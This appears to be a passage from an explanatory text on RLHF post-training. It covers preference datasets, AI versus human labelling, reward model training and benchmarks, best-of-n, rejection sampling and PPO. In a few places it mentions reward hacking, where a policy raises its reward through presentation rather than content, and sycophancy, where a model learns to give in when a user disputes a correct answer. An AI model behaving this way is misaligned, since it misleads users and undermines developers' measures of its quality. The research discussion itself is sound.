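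Training annotators helps even more, though the improvement is harder to interpret. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. The researchers had rewritten their criteria, tested annotators before hiring them, and required at least 90% agreement on inspected batches. The earlier disagreements were partly about how an assistant should handle topics like gun control and marijuana legalisation. On such topics, higher agreement may only mean that the annotators had learned what the researchers wanted.

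### UltraFeedback: GPT-4 as the judge

UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, replaced human annotators with GPT-4. Various models answer each prompt, GPT-4 scores the answers, and a program turns the scores into pairs. If four answers score 4.5, 4.0, 2.5 and 2.0, the first becomes the chosen answer and one of the others becomes the rejected answer. Zephyr learned from these pairs, and Tülu 3 later used the same design with newer models and GPT-4o as the judge.

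Wang and colleagues say this approach gives better labels than earlier, loosely controlled human datasets, but they see three limits. The labels can't be better than GPT-4's judgement, and GPT-4 picks the right answer in only 86.0% of cases in RewardBench, a test for reward models. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. OpenAI's terms of use may also restrict commercial use of the data.

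*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to check five open preference datasets and found many doubtful pairs. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, Tülu 3's data and the original HelpSteer, the reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. HelpSteer has human ratings, so the problem isn't confined to AI judges. The reward model also makes mistakes, and many pairs may be close calls, so a lower score doesn't prove that the label is wrong. The scores conflicted with far fewer labels in the fifth dataset, which contains programming answers, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to spot than a slightly weaker explanation.

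Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture from all five datasets, keeping pairs with good prompts and a consistent preference order. It was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's data, and models trained on it did better on key tests. This suggests that some of the doubtful pairs were harmful, although the selection changed the prompts as well as the labels.

### Delta learning: pairs without a judge

It is possible to make preference pairs without asking anyone to judge them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose the following procedure:

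1. Take a set of prompts. They used the 271,000 prompts behind Tülu 3's preference data.
2. Have one model answer every prompt, and mark all its answers "chosen". Their best version used Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters.
3. Have a smaller model from the same family answer the same prompts, and mark all its answers "rejected". Here it had 1.5 billion parameters.
4. Train the student on the pairs with DPO (a later section explains how it works).

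The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers. According to the hypothesis, a student can learn from this difference even if it can already write better answers than either of them.

Geng and colleagues first tested this by counting the bold headings in a model's answers. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But when they trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the preference reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it stayed close to the original average, at 6.1. The model had learned to write more headings rather than to write three. The experiment supports the hypothesis and shows that a model can overshoot by a wide margin when the two answers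 differ in only one respect.

The full procedure worked about as well as a much more expensive one. The student, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT, averaged 57.2 on eleven tests. The 3B model that generated the chosen answers was hardly any stronger, at 57.5. Training on the delta pairs raised the student's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for training on Tülu 3's own preference data, whose chosen answers came from models as large as 72 billion parameters. However, the student had already been trained to imitate strong models during SFT, so the complete recipe still depended on them.

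Why should two weak models be able to improve a stronger one? Geng and colleagues prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier. They measure each model's quality by the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the ideal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Write $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the models that supply the chosen and rejected labels, and $\alpha_0$ for the student. With enough dimensions and the right amount of training, the student very probably improves if

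$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \, s$$

Here $s$ measures how much the difference between the two teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. For example, if two poor teachers have 0.4 and 0.1 and a good student has 0.8, the left side is 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108, so the student improves as long as $s$ is below 0.135. In a space with very many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, which keeps $s$ near zero. The errors of real language models may be less independent, since these models often learn from similar text.

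Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate samples of their answers from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the difference in ratings between the paired models grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or the 14B made it worse. In both cases, even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, and training made the student less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected answers. Very weak teachers helped less, and pairing the 1.5B model with the 0.5B raised the student's average by only 2.1 points.

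### The mix behind Olmo 3 Instruct

Ai2 combined delta pairs with AI-judged ones for Olmo 3 Instruct. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, list what went into the 7B version:

| Pairs | How Ai2 made them |
|---|---|
| 125,000 | Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers, Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones |
| 125,000 | GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 open models of varying strength |
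| 10,000 | conversations of several turns, half with an artificial history and half from a model talking to itself |

The two large parts, delta pairs and judged pairs, complement each other. The answers in delta pairs differ in quality by a large and consistent amount, but the difference always comes from the contrast between the same two models. The judged pairs draw on more varied answers, and Ai2 included weak models in the pool so that the rejected answers would be clearly worse. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 relied on delta pairs because too few open models showed their reasoning to fill such a pool.

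Delta pairs can also teach a model unintended habits, such as giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, as a later section describes.

### Human or AI labels

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3 at about $10,000, or less than four cents per prompt. The annotators of *BeaverTails* earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour in 2023. If a comparison takes three minutes, one human judgement for each of Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts would cost about $108,000 at $8 an hour. HelpSteer3's standard of three to five annotators would multiply that cost, and people with science degrees are usually paid more than $8 an hour.

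Recent models judge answers at least as consistently as ordinary crowdworkers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) reports a study in which 468 crowdworkers assessed how well 900 answers supported the user's own agency, with about five assessments per answer. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient, alpha, that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. OpenAI's o3 reached 0.583 against the average human score, while individual workers reached 0.320 against the average of the others. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they reviewed cases where it disagreed with the workers, though they had also written o3's instructions.

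Matching the judgements of careful experts is a stricter test for a model. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two authors each judged the same 200 pairs of answers to HH-RLHF prompts. They agreed with each other on 78.0% of the pairs (kappa 0.527) and with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 75.5% and 75.0% (kappa 0.451 for both). With only 200 pairs, a gap of about three points could be chance. The model was roughly as good as a second expert here, although it disagreed with each person on about a quarter of the pairs.

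Consistent labels can still be wrong. Averaging five people's scores removes much of the error if their mistakes are unrelated. But if a model prefers answers that resemble its own, asking it five times mostly repeats that preference. Groups of people share biases too, but a developer can recruit different people.

It is harder to say which labels produce better models, because datasets rarely differ only in the labeller. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70B model as a reward model on several datasets and tested how often it picked the better answer. It scored 78.5% when trained on all of HelpSteer3, which has human labels, and 76.3% and 73.6% when trained on two collections that mix human and AI labels. The prompts and answers also differed, so the higher score can't be attributed entirely to the human labels.

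Geng and colleagues came closer to a controlled test of labels, though they used no human ones. They had GPT-4o relabel their best set of delta pairs, and it agreed with the rule "the larger model is better" on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule, so changing nearly a fifth of the labels had little effect. Developers who want to raise scores on tests like these seem to have little reason to pay for more precise judgements.

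Most of those tests have correct answers, so they don't settle whose preferences a model should follow when people reasonably differ. Human datasets also reflect who the annotators are and what instructions they receive. HelpSteer3's annotators came from 77 countries and regions, but 85% of those who judged its general questions were in the United States, Britain or Canada. Nvidia asked its programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, so their preferences partly reflect Nvidia's idea of good code.

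An AI judge also has preferences, which come from its training and instructions. Outsiders can read the labels produced by a closed model such as GPT-4.1, but can't find out whose judgements shaped them. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest models to use as judges. They take this as a sign that expert labels remain valuable, at least for difficult subjects. There is also a case for human labels on questions of taste and values, because developers can recruit people from the groups they want to serve and publish who they were, as OpenAssistant did with its survey.

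## Training a reward model and testing it before use

Developers use preference pairs to train the reward model, which scores the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. Before using it, they have to check whether its scores are good enough to train on, which is difficult.

### Construction and loss

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and its output layer converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers usually take an instruction-tuned model and replace its output layer with one that gives a single number. They feed in a prompt with a complete answer and use the number at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text. Training adjusts the new layer together with the rest of the model.

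The pairs contain choices but no scores to aim for. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual version for reward models. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

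Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}})-r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores answer A to the bread question at 3.1 and answer B at 1.9. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or 0.77. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. If someone mistakenly recorded that choice as B, the loss is 1.46.

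The lower the probability the reward model gives a label, the more training changes the gap between the two scores. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.77, training on that label widens the gap with a gradient of 0.23 (1 minus 0.77), while training on the reversed label narrows it with a gradient of 0.77, more than three times as large. Wrong labels therefore do the most damage on pairs that the model already ranks correctly with high confidence.

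One score per answer can't represent every set of preferences. In the earlier example of nine volunteers, majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three scores can reproduce that cycle, so a reward model trained on such votes will fail to match at least one of the majorities.

### Only differences carry meaning

Amazon chose an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for the last stage of Rufus-Air. Before training, Chang and colleagues used it to score the existing answers in three preference datasets:

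| Dataset | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The rejected Arena answers score about 16 points higher on average than the chosen HH-RLHF answers. They may well be better, since newer models wrote them, but the scores don't show this. The loss only compares two answers to the same prompt, so training doesn't ensure that scores are comparable across prompts or that zero separates good answers from bad ones.

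Average differences can also mislead. By the formula, a gap of 4.98 means a 99% chance of winning, but a reward model with that average gap on the Arena pairs may still get many of them wrong. For example, gaps of 8, 8 and −1.06 average 4.98, but the rejected answer scores higher in the third pair. Finding out how often the model is right requires counting the pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher.

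### How Skywork cleaned 40 million pairs

By 2025, open reward models had largely stopped improving. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, then the standard test, shared a base model or had very similar training data. Their laboratory, Skywork AI, kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and worked on the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs.

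In the first stage, people and language models worked together:

1. Language models described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user wanted, and how to judge the answers.
2. Annotators checked a small "gold" set by hand. They could consult search engines and chat models, and had to look up facts and have code run, but the final judgement was theirs.
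3. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the gold set. For every gold pair it got wrong, they fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For those it got right, they fetched fewer the more confident it was. A correct prediction with a probability of 0.77 led to two.
4. A group of language models voted on the fetched pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

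Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage, which needed no people, kept a pair if the original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. In total, 26 million pairs remained. When people later checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed.

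Fewer than 20 annotators together judged 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. They made roughly 100,000 judgements in total, each costing an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

These judgements helped a great deal, mainly because of how the annotators made them. Their careful checking seems to have contributed more than their taste. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of tests. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. When they also had the descriptions from step 1, the gain was 1.1 points, and when they could use search engines and other tools as well, it was 3.2. In a separate trial, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points.

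This is at odds with the delta learning experiments, in which relabelling a fifth of the pairs hardly affected the student. However, Geng and colleagues tested the assistant at the end of training, mostly on tasks with correct answers, while Liu and colleagues tested how well the reward model picked the better answer.

The finished models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Across seven tests, the versions built on Qwen3 average from 70.9 for the smallest to 79.3 for the largest, and those built on Llama from 72.3 to 85.8. The best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An experimental Llama version that also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed reached 88.6. In a trial with an earlier, smaller version of the data, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to outscore the earlier 70B model. Liu and colleagues don't explain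 why the 8B Llama version scores 6.5 points higher than the 8B Qwen3 version that Amazon used, even though both learned from the same data.

Uncurated data helped much less. Training on all the popular public datasets together gave an average of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. A reward model can also learn one group's preferences well and still perform poorly on other tests. The model trained on 100,000 Arena votes was the best of these models at predicting other Arena votes (69.4%), but it averaged only 61.7 over all seven tests.

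### Reward models that write a critique

A reward model that outputs only a number cannot write out its reasoning before scoring an answer. Some newer reward models keep the language model's ordinary output layer, so they can write an assessment before giving a score or naming the better answer. For the bread question, such a model might write that cold speeds up starch crystallisation, note that answer B claims the opposite, and choose A. A developer can read the assessment to see what went wrong, though the written reasons may not have determined the verdict.

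RM-R1, a set of open models from 2025, works this way. Liu and colleagues compare it with models that only give a number. Among benchmarks for reward models, RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday task, and RM-Bench uses pairs of answers that differ in small errors or in style.

| Reward model | Output | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | number | 95.1 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| RM-R1, 32B (on Qwen) | critique | 92.9 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
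| RM-R1, 32B (on a DeepSeek-trained Qwen) | critique | 90.9 | 69.8 | 83.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (on Qwen3) | number | 93.7 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (on Llama) | number | 96.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |

RM-R1 scores higher on RM-Bench than the older 70B model with less than half the parameters, which suggests that writing out reasoning before judging helps a reward model catch small errors. Skywork's better data helped more, but that comparison comes from RM-R1's competitors and doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

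Comparing one model at different reasoning settings better isolates the effect of writing out reasoning. On JudgeBench, a test of hard questions with correct answers, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 74.8 at its low reasoning setting, 81.9 at medium and 86.2 at high. The 8B Llama version of Skywork's model scored 80.0. It did better than o3-mini at high on knowledge questions (76.6 against 67.5) but worse on code (78.6 against 100). Working through a program step by step can expose a bug, but more reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

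Writing a critique takes more computation than giving a score. The model can produce a number in one pass over the answer, but it has to generate a critique token by token. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage samples 4,096 answers per step, so critiques of 300 tokens each would add about 1.2 million tokens to every step. Repeating the assessment and taking a majority vote multiplies this again, for little gain in at least one case. Taking 32 votes raised the score of the 70B version of J1, another critique-writing model, from 72.9 to 73.7 on a test of correctness.

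Written verdicts can also be too coarse for training. When Malik and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to rate answers from 1 to 10, the models often gave several answers the same rating. Asking a model to pick the best of four answers avoids ties but doesn't give each answer its own score.

### Held-out pairs and RewardBench 2

The simplest test is to set aside some pairs before training and count how often the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The highest realistic accuracy depends on how consistent the labels are. If two careful people agree on only 75% of pairs, a reward model that agrees with one of them 75% of the time may be as good as the other person. The held-out pairs also share the quirks of the training pairs, so if the annotators liked long answers, a model that has only learned to prefer longer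 answers will do well on both.

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a common test for reward models, with prompts and pairs of answers for chat, reasoning and safety. The best models soon scored above 90%, but higher scores didn't reliably mean better results elsewhere. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues likewise found that models whose RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve on newer tests.

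Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder and more useful. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | the answer without factual errors |
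| Precise instruction following | 160 | the answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | the correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | the right decision to comply or refuse |
| Focus | 495 | the answer to the question actually asked |
| Ties | 102 | any of several equally correct answers |

When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above "brown". The ties domain therefore checks whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the margin between them exceeds the spread among the correct answers. Suppose red gets 4.0, green 3.5 and brown 1.0. The margin is 2.5 and the spread is 0.5, so the model passes both checks. If red got 7.0 instead, the spread would be 3.5 and the model would fail the second check. A policy trained with that reward model would learn to say "red"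 every time.

The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so a ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a focus prompt.

Models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the old one. The strongest Bradley–Terry models before Skywork's new series reached about 76 or 77. In a version of the results table available in April 2026, Skywork's 8B Llama model leads with 84.1, and Liu and colleagues report 86.5 for the experimental version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scores 79.5. It is much better than Skywork's model at maths (89.8 against 77.6) and much worse at focus (80.5 against 98.4). The general-purpose judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the table gives little idea of what the strongest current models would score.

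Later results aren't always comparable either. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests AI judges with and without written evaluation "skills". It leaves out the ties domain and reserves 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases for developing the skills.

The average hides large differences between domains. Skywork's 8B Qwen3 model scores 96.4 on focus and 94.0 on safety, but only 50.0 on precise instruction following. Chang and colleagues left instruction-following prompts out of Rufus-Air's last stage because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether an answer met complex constraints.

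To find out what raises the scores, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models of their own. The starting model made a large difference. With the same preference data, a model built on the 8B Llama base scored 64.9, while one built on Meta's finished assistant scored 72.8. A 7B Qwen model beat their 70B models at maths. Mixing two sources of preference data worked better than using either alone, because Skywork's earlier data helped more with safety and focus, while Tülu's helped more with factuality. Some models also benefited from a second epoch, although the usual advice was to stop after one to avoid overfitting.

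### Do better scores lead to better assistants?

How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on what the reward model is for. In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning, to write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, then used 113 reward models to pick among them. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results of the answers they picked, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Scores in the factuality domain were the best predictor. This is strong evidence that RewardBench 2 is useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-N selection, although all the answers came from one small model.

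RewardBench 2 scores predicted results much less well for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tülu model against 17 of their reward models. The model scored 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and the version Ai2 had trained with DPO scored 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the model to about the same level as the DPO version. Poor reward models produced worse results, but above a modest threshold, further accuracy made little difference.

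Some of the most accurate reward models, built on Meta's Llama assistant, gave much worse results with a policy from Tülu's branch of the same family. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's data and the policy on Tülu's prompts. Changing how closely training kept the policy to its starting point didn't remove the problem, and other reward model benchmarks didn't predict it either.

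Liu and colleagues found a closer link. They trained two policies against four reward models and averaged the results on four tests of open-ended answers, which AI judges graded:

| Reward model | Its average on seven reward model tests | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
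| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

More accurate reward models produced better policies in both columns, and a Llama-based reward model worked best even for the Qwen policy, so the reward model and policy do not always need to come from the same family. The tests may explain part of the disagreement with Malik and colleagues. Most of their tests have correct answers, whereas AI judges graded these policies, and a reward model trained partly on AI judgements may favour the same kinds of answers as those judges. The best reward model here also scored higher on RewardBench 2, with 84.1 compared with 76.1 for the best one that Malik and colleagues trained.

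The weakest reward model improved the Qwen policy by almost six points but made the Llama policy worse. A reward model's usefulness depends partly on the policy it trains, and a single benchmark score cannot capture that dependence.

### Why a more accurate reward model can teach less

Accuracy measures whether answers are in the right order, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a policy writes four answers, which two reward models score as follows, from the truly best answer to the worst:

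| | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 6 of 6 |
| Reward model 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 5 of 6 |

Simple reinforcement learning strengthens an answer in proportion to how far its score is above average. Reward model 1 puts the best answer 0.015 above average, and reward model 2 puts it 2.25 above. The policy learns much faster from the second, even though it misranks two of the answers. Noam Razin and colleagues, whose work Malik and colleagues cite, found that both this spread and accuracy affect the results of reinforcement learning. Some algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt. This removes the difference in size but also turns tiny random differences into strong signals.

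A reward model also has to tell apart answers from the one policy being trained. These may be much more alike than the answers in a benchmark, which come from many models and often differ in obvious ways. Amazon's results with HelpSteer3 are consistent with this. HelpSteer3 had a larger average gap between chosen and rejected answers than the other two datasets, but when Rufus-Air trained on the HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly and scientific reasoning got worse. Amazon ended up using the prompts from HH-RLHF, which had the smallest gap. This evidence is only suggestive, because the prompts also differ in other ways.

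Reward models also tend to favour answers from models in their own family. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and the reward models from each family ranked that family's answers higher than the other reward models did. The effect was slight, and they don't show that it causes the poor results with mismatched families.

A benchmark's answers are fixed in advance, but a policy in training can move towards whatever the reward model overrates. On RM-Bench, Skywork's 8B Qwen3 reward model picks the better answer 85.7% of the time when both are similar in style, but only 70.1% when the worse one is better presented. This weakness lowers the model's benchmark score by a few points, but a policy trained with it can earn more reward by improving its presentation instead of its content.

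Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the recipe of the highest-scoring reward model in their own setup, rather than download the model itself for this kind of training. Before a long run, a developer can also sample several answers per prompt from the policy, check by hand whether the reward model ranks them sensibly, and see whether the scores differ enough to learn from.

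## Optimising answers against the reward model

A reward model can score any answer, including answers no annotator has seen. Developers use these scores to get better answers from the policy while keeping it close to the reference model. The simplest method picks the highest-scoring of several answers without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce answers that score higher.

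### Reward minus distance

The usual objective weighs reward against distance from the reference model. In the form given by *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score $r$ of the answers $y$ that the policy writes to the training prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was after instruction tuning. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of that movement. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved:

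$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If training doubles the probability of an answer, that answer contributes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, each time the policy generates it. An answer that has become less likely contributes a negative amount, but the average over the policy's answers is never below zero, and it is zero only if the distributions before and after training are identical.

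Suppose the bread question had only two possible answers. The reference model writes the correct answer A a third of the time and the wrong answer B two thirds of the time, and the reward model gives them 1.8 and 0.3. The best policy has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The weight $\beta$ decides how far the policy moves:

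| | Probability of A | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Best policy, $\beta$ = 5 | 40% | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Best policy, $\beta$ = 1 | 69% | 1.34 | 0.27 |
| Best policy, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 91% | 1.66 | 0.73 |
| No penalty, $\beta$ = 0 | 100% | 1.80 | 1.10 |

With $\beta$ = 1, a policy that always answers A would score 1.80 − 1.10 = 0.70, less than the 0.80 of the unchanged reference model. The best policy scores 1.34 − 0.27 = 1.07 and still answers B almost a third of the time.

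The formula can't be used directly with real models because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many answers to list, even at 100 tokens. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that PPO and GRPO, described below, only approximate the objective.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are meaningful. The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the ideal policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model had scored that answer highly by mistake.

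Even so, some developers leave the penalty out. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several works that report better results with $\beta$ = 0. Chang and colleagues also set it to zero for Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, where programs check the answers. In the web search stage, where a language model grades the answers, they kept a weight of 0.001. The policy's entropy, which measures how random its token choices are, had risen from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty, but rose only to 0.94 with it.

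The penalty seems more important when the reward comes from a learned model, because text unlike the model's training data may change the score. A program that compares a final number with the correct one gives the same result whatever the surrounding text.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* answers and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. This method, which Malik and colleagues used to test reward models, needs no further training of the policy.

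Picking the best of *n* changes the distribution of answers, so it also has a KL divergence from the original model. Researchers commonly give it as

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is an upper limit and not, as earlier papers had claimed, the exact value. They also show that the selected answer beats a single fresh answer at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time:

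| Answers sampled | KL, at most | Win rate against one answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

If a model writes 17 answers with different scores, each is equally likely to score highest, so the best of the first 16 beats the 17th in 16 cases out of 17. This is the limit on the win rate when the reward model's scores determine the winner. People would choose the selected answer less often, because they don't always agree with the reward model.

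The KL formula can be far off when a model has few possible answers. In the two-answer example, the best of 16 is almost always A, and the true divergence is 1.09 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, because a model hardly ever writes the same long answer twice. A result by Beirami and colleagues implies that the error at *n* = 16 is below 0.0005 nats if no answer has a probability above one in a million.

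It is hard to improve on best-of-n without causing more drift. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which it achieved higher win rates than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. Its main drawback is the computation it needs, since every question requires generating and scoring *n* answers. It also depends on the model writing a good answer fairly often. If only one answer in a thousand is good, 16 attempts will include a good one just 1.6% of the time.

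### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling moves the extra computation from use to training. Developers sample several answers per prompt, keep the best one, and fine-tune the model on these selected answers as in instruction tuning. This makes the model more likely to write such answers on the first attempt. They can then repeat the procedure with the improved model, whose best answers should be better still.

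Meta relied on this method for its Llama models. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, a set of course slides, describe how it changed between versions. For Llama 2, in 2023, each round of preference training combined rejection sampling with PPO, and Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Llama 3, in 2024, went through six rounds, each with the following steps:

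1. Use a reward model trained on preference data.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt.
3. Keep the answers that score best.
4. Fine-tune the model on them.
5. Train it further on preference pairs with DPO.

Each round started from the best models of the previous one. The reward model only filtered answers, and Meta did not use reinforcement learning to train the model on scores for its own new answers. Rejection sampling is still used alongside other methods. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, has a round of it between two stages of reinforcement learning.

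Rejection sampling makes little use of the reward model's scores. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt and the reward model gives them 17, 12, 9 and 2. The policy trains only on the first, so it doesn't learn that the last was bad. A top answer that scored slightly higher than the others also counts as much as one that scored much higher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists negative feedback among the advantages of RLHF over instruction tuning, because it shows the model which answers to avoid. PPO and GRPO both provide this feedback.

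### PPO, step by step

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. To work out what to expect, it uses a *value model*, which reads a prompt and an unfinished answer and predicts the reward to come. Training therefore involves four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. One iteration, adapted to language models from the general outline in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), goes as follows:

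1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The program subtracts the KL penalty from the score.
4. The value model estimates the expected reward at each token, and the program calculates each token's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse things turned out than the value model expected.
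5. The program updates the policy, often several times on the same batch.
6. It also updates the value model, to bring its predictions closer to the rewards that the answers received.

Step 3 uses a rearrangement of the objective described in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Since the KL divergence is an average over answers, each answer can carry its own share:

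$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

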